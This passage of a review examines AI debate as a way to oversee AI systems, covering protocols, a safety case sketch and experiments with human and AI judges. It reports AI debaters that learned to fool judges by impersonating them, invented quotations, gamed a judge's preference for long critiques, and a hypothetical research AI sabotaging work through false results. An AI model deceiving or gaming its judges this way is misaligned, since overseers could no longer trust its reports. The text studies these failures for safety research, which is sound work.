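|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | About *T* log *T* for a task of *T* steps | Unlimited | A fixed number of human judgements | Someone can write out the whole argument in steps people can check |
| Prover-estimator debate | The prover must know the answer to every part; the estimator does a multiple of the prover's work | Similar to the estimator's for a lying prover; unlimited for a lying estimator | A consistency check each round and one small claim at the end | The true answer has a stable argument, and the estimator knows what the prover knows |
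| The 2026 result on judge effort | No limit | Unlimited | About 20 to 30 bits for a million to a billion operations | The judge checks a single step without error |

All three protocols rely on competition between two debaters, partly because the best-known theorems about a single system proving its answer to a judge fail when some steps depend on human judgement. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for such tasks, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

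### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with passages several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a small model with one billion parameters, and Guan and Hou repeated the training with models of three and eight billion. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

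Neither side learned its role. The estimator's errors fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

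Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory even if ordinary training can't find the honest strategy. This is a fair warning about a theorem that shows only that a good Bob exists. Their evidence doesn't establish their claim that the failure comes from a structural mismatch rather than from scale. They themselves name model size and computing power among the likely causes, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

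Their training also departed from the theory. In the protocol, the estimator loses exactly what the prover gains, but Guan and Hou trained it to match the stand-in judge's verdicts on subclaims. Matching verdicts should have been easier, so the failure suggests these models could not do the basic task. Guan and Hou do not regard the result as a refutation of the protocol. They kept the debates short and included no test with deliberately hidden mistakes, so the experiment does not show whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

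### What the theorems assume about people

The protocols address the misinformation evidence about how much work refutation takes. They limit how much work an honest debater has to do or how much the judge has to read, and prover-estimator debate lets the honest side win without locating the mistake. The protocols do much less about judges who keep believing something false.

The theorists represent human judgement as an oracle, a device that returns an answer to any question. The oracle has no memory, even in versions where its answers vary at random. A claim refuted in one round therefore cannot affect its answer in the next, so the continued influence effect cannot occur. Giving the final question to a new judge would come close to this, but that judge would still have prior beliefs.

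The oracle also defines what counts as correct. In the caffeine example, Alice wins by predicting how many people would call a study flawed. If three-quarters of them share a misunderstanding about statistics, the debater who predicts their mistaken answer wins. Asking more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

Even rare mistakes can decide a debate if a debater can choose where the judge looks. Suppose a judge correctly assesses 99% of the steps in a sound million-step argument and is wrong about the other 10,000. A dishonest Bob who knows the judge's weaknesses can win every time by pointing to one of those 10,000 steps. This choice is powerful because the verdict depends on so few checks. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when people give wrong answers to some of the questions.

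Charlie Steiner raised a version of this problem with Brown-Cohen and Irving. If people tend to believe claims that sound positive and doubt claims that sound negative, Alice can exploit the bias because she writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob could protect himself by predicting what people will say instead of what is true. But biased judgements may contradict one another, and Alice could then catch him either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself.

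Irving accepted that this is a big issue. In his view, debate is a faster way to get the answer people would reach if they examined every branch of an argument. If their bias would lead them to a harmful answer even then, debate can fail whether or not the debaters are honest. He thought some protocols might withstand certain kinds of systematic error, and hoped for more research on them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in the sketch does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains it with prover-estimator debate and has to defend four claims: that the system has learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, that playing well means making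 few mistakes, that the error rate stays low once the system is in use, and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

The second claim depends on human input. The sketch assumes that people's judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates send to them. To make this more plausible, it limits the system to technical questions about AI research and excludes value judgements, expecting people to have less systematic bias on technical questions. According to the sketch, no one can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis.

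A developer could not support the assumption by testing judges on a random sample of claims, because debaters trained to win will tend to present the claims on which judges are easiest to mislead. The developer would have to test judges on questions from debates between trained debaters.

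## AI debates before human judges: hidden texts and COVID-19 claims

In the theorems about debate, the judge is a device that answers questions and remembers nothing. A human judge remembers refuted claims and may have had an opinion before the debate began. Researchers first tested debate on questions that judges could have no opinion about, and later on COVID-19, when many people already had strong opinions about it.

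### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The early experiments used QuALITY, the reading test on which Guan and Hou later trained their models. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate its questions before human judges. Each side had one turn in one experiment and two in another. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

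Longer debates worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The study had 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which the judge never saw. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge could question both in every round and decided when to end the debate.

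Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after these debates and 74% of the time after consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

Judges had a reason to stop early, because they lost 0.05 points for each extra round. Raising their confidence in the right answer from 80% to 90% earned 0.17 points, more than the penalty for three rounds, but going from 95% to 98% earned less than the penalty for one. A third of their mistakes came in debates that they had ended after a single round or straight after changing their minds, which gave the debaters no chance to answer the judge's latest reasoning. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

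Lying seems to have taken more work than telling the truth in these debates. Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, so they showed the judge both speeches at once to keep the timing from revealing who was lying. Brandolini's law would suggest that lying takes less work, but a dishonest debater in this game had to make a false answer fit a story that the opponent had also read, which is harder than writing whatever sounds good.

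The rules also made it pointless to invent quotations. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The website highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word and no debater had to spend a turn exposing a false one. Public argument has no such device, as Borel found when she checked the claim about NASA's ice data.

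Verified quotations can still mislead if a debater omits the passage that changes their meaning. In the consultancies, 52% of the judges' mistakes came from an adviser hiding the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage, which may be why debate did better. On real research questions, though, the evidence is rarely all in one text that both sides have read.

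AI debaters did not do as well at first. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success in 2024 with AI debaters they had optimised to be persuasive. Their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on the hidden-text task, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

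These experiments provide little evidence about belief bias, because the stories were fiction and no judge had spent years believing a wrong answer. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer.

### Judges who already had opinions about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people do start with strong beliefs. They took claims about COVID-19 from a dataset that experts had labeled by checking the claims against journal articles. GPT-4o filtered these claims, keeping those that had a plausible false version, could be checked and might interact with people's existing beliefs. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand and kept 121. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

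The judges were 68 Americans selected from 650 who took a survey. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptical, meaning they thought that people had made the virus and that vaccines or masks did not work.

Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them in each round. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Its instructions said that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". After the debate or consultancy, the judge answered again. A session took about 11 minutes.

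Both sides could cite web pages. The researchers had collected factual sources for the true version of each claim and misinformation for the false version, so the honest debater did not have to search for evidence. The citations were less reliable than the yellow quotations in the story debates, because GPT-4o had expanded the search excerpts to give the debaters more to cite, and judges could not read the sources themselves.

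| Judges and condition | Right before | Right after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% | −7.4 |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |
| All, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |
| All, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points over their own first answers. The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones, but those figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. Debate's lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy had lowered their accuracy. Among sceptical judges, the lead of 4.7 points was not statistically significant.

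The comparison with consultancy is also flawed. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancies, but first answers reflect what people know about COVID-19 and are weak evidence of how well they weigh an argument.

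The gain from 63.2% to 70.1% avoids that problem because it compares the judges with themselves. Some of the gain might still have come from spending 11 minutes thinking about the claim. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without help.

### A truthful adviser, a lying adviser and both together

Experiments with a single AI persuader could not show whether the truth does better when both sides speak. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to make that comparison. Their consultancy sessions, regrouped by whether the adviser was defending the right answer, come out as follows:

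| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser defending the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser defending the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Both, in a debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

The truthful adviser raised accuracy by 22 points when it argued alone, and the lying one lowered it by 23. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found similarly balanced effects when GPT-4o argued for and against conspiracy theories. If the two effects had cancelled out in debate, the judges' accuracy would have been 63%. It was seven points higher, so hearing both cases favoured the true one.

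This is some of the most direct evidence from human judges of AI debates for the central claim. However, the advantage is small, and it came from debates in which each side could cite prepared sources. Adding a lying opponent to an honest adviser lowered accuracy from 84% to 70%, while adding an honest opponent to a lying adviser raised it from 37% to 70%. An overseer who does not know whether the adviser is honest may therefore still prefer debate.

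The debaters mostly argued about evidence. Two AI models classified the debaters' tactics, and both identified conflicting evidence in 67% of the debates but rarely identified stories or appeals to empathy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a case that worried Irving and colleagues, in which a debater tells a moving story that its opponent never answers.

### Belief bias among judges who start out wrong

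Irving and colleagues worried that belief bias might make a judge hold on to a falsehood. The comparison between mainstream and sceptical judges is a weaker test of this than it seems. Before the debates, sceptical judges were only two points less accurate than mainstream ones, so the truth can't often have conflicted with just one group's beliefs. For example, someone who distrusts masks can easily accept that cloth masks work badly.

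Judges who were wrong about the claim itself provide a better test. Combining the accuracy figures with the share of judges who changed their answers gives these results for debate:

- Mainstream judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer about 43% of the time, while those who started out right switched to the wrong one about 13% of the time.
- For sceptical judges, the figures were about 46% and 17%.

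In both groups, debate therefore corrected judges at a much higher rate than it misled them. But more than half of the judges who started with the wrong answer still gave it at the end.

Debate was also less likely to correct judges who were more confident in a wrong answer. It corrected 62% of those who began with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. Belief bias would produce roughly this pattern, but some stubbornness was reasonable, because the reported rates imply that highly confident judges were right about 70% of the time at the start, compared with about 57% for the others.

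Debate made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After a consultancy, judges would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

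Across all the claims, the honest side won 70% of debates, but the dishonest side won about two-thirds of those in which the judge was confidently wrong at the start. A debater free to choose its answer could therefore win more often by lying in those cases, if it could recognise them. The debaters in this study did not know the judge's first answer, but a trained system might learn to predict common misconceptions or infer them from the judge's questions.

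### AI judges and climate claims

Rahman and colleagues also used AI models as judges. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debate, almost the same as the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 77.3% when they gave it a human participant's age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics, and to 78.5% when both debaters also knew these details. Letting both debaters tailor their cases to the judge therefore did not help the dishonest side overall.

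These AI judges are poor stand-ins for people with the same beliefs. Personas made GPT-4o more accurate but did not make it agree more with the human judges. It matched their verdicts 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without. The 66% is only slightly higher than the agreement of about 61% expected between two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time and made unrelated mistakes.

The researchers repeated the AI experiments with claims about climate change, but without human judges. GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both became much less accurate when a consultant defended the wrong answer, and debate kept their accuracy steadier. GPT-4o's judgments also depended on whether the honest debater spoke first.

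The sample of climate claims is also unbalanced, so a judge who called every claim true would be right about 80% of the time. The paper reports 184 claims, but its counts of 146 true and 37 false add up to 183. The climate result suggests that debate's steadying effect on AI judges is not limited to COVID-19, but it provides no further evidence about human belief bias.

### Unfamiliar science and a stronger debater

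*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* put judges' beliefs in sharper conflict with the truth. Its ten topics were scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Judges first said which of two general statements they believed, such as whether or not anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, each consistent with one of the general ones. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it only funded research and then lost interest.

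Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. They wrote their arguments for each round simultaneously. In the first round of the supersonic debate, the honest debater pointed to Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976, while the dishonest debater argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Neither could show the judge a verified quotation, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had to decide from the debaters' conflicting claims alone.

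| Judges' general belief at the start | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Wrong | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Each of the 92 debate judges read a single debate. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, and the overall rise in accuracy was statistically significant. Accuracy more than doubled among people with the wrong general belief, but there were only 45 of them, and that rise was not significant on its own. The 80 people in the consultancy group became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

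The rise of 16 points probably overstates the effect of debate. This group started well below chance, which left more room to improve. Its final lead of nine points over consultancy could easily be random variation, since the group was so small. Two other groups, which read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, gained 11 and 4 points. Across all 324 judges in the three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

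Discussion did not help after that. Accuracy in the group that talked with other people went from 63.0% to 62.2%. But taking a majority vote among three judges who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers formed these groups of three afterwards from judges who had answered separately, so a persuasive but mistaken judge could not sway the others.

As in the COVID-19 study, most people who began with the wrong belief still chose the wrong answer after the debate, even though the studies used different subjects, debaters and rules. An important weakness of the newer study is that its researchers wrote the statements themselves and no experts in these fields checked them.

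AI judges did worse in this study. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the wrong general belief, it chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. They had told it both to stay in character and to change its mind for good reasons, so the fall may reflect how it follows instructions more than belief bias.

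### When the critic is no better than the judge

Debate can also have no effect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges on code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. One model proposed a solution and another criticised it. The criticism helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them.

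For two pairs of models, the critic was about as good as the judge, and debate made no difference. The rate at which judges checked the solutions also fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. They treated the disagreement as testimony instead of working through the disputed step. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors reacted to disagreement between experts in much the same way.

Letting the two sides answer each other had no measurable benefit over a single critique. This does not show that a liar's defence is harmless, because no one had to lie. *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains that the critic could agree with the solution.

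### Debaters trained to win

The AI debaters in the COVID-19 and unfamiliar-science studies followed instructions to argue for an answer. Training models to win is a harder test of debate, because they can learn lies that nobody thought to include in the instructions.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models on debates about hidden texts. The debaters had to defend a wrong answer half of the time, so the training rewarded successful lies as well as successful refutations. Judges still became more accurate, whereas a 2023 attempt at such training had not produced a significant gain. The researchers expected better debaters to lead to better verdicts as long as models get better at refuting as they get better at arguing, a condition close to debate's central claim.

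Google DeepMind's experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. The same model solved each problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob. Bob received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, so the training rewarded successful attacks on correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Training Alice without an opponent taught her to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks in which she impersonated the judge or Bob. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob as her opponent, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer. Training that rewarded her only for matching the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed nearly half the gap between training without an opponent and training on known answers.

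This success depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer without any instruction to do so, and Bob won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. This resembles a Gish gallop, except that the critic used it, often against correct solutions. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped it but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake.

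Bob learned to argue less honestly when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to short replies. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a chance to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. The yellow highlighting from the story debates would have shown the judge which quotations were invented, without using up any of her reply.

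The researchers then tested whether knowing the truth is enough to persuade the judge. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they trained him directly on the known answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from.

That result counts against the central claim, because Bob could learn to find the truth much faster than he could learn to get it accepted. The result may depend on the judge, though, since a person might respond better to a good explanation than a small model does. The trained debaters in these experiments have not yet faced confidently mistaken people like those who judged the COVID-19 debates.

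### Whether refuted claims still affect the judge

A three-group design like that of the warehouse fire experiments would measure how much a refuted claim still influences people. The experiments with human judges instead compared people's answers before and after a debate, or compared debate with consultancy. A judge who ended with the right answer might still have half-believed several of the liar's claims.

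We also learn little from these designs about how long the effects last. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer as soon as each debate ended, so a test a week later would have measured the effect of being told the answer. Rahman and colleagues asked for the final judgment at the end of the session. A verdict used for training also comes right after the debate, so a delayed test is less relevant to the reward than to how one debate affects judges in the next.

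One condition in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer to measuring lingering influence. Its 89 judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, a judge who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected the judge's general belief, the second question should have become easier too.

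Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The paper concludes that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the second figure was not significantly better than guessing. After the debate, judges who had started with the wrong general belief were right 48% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. The debate may have persuaded them without changing their old belief, or it may never have persuaded them. The results don't show which, because these judges were not asked who had won the debate they read.
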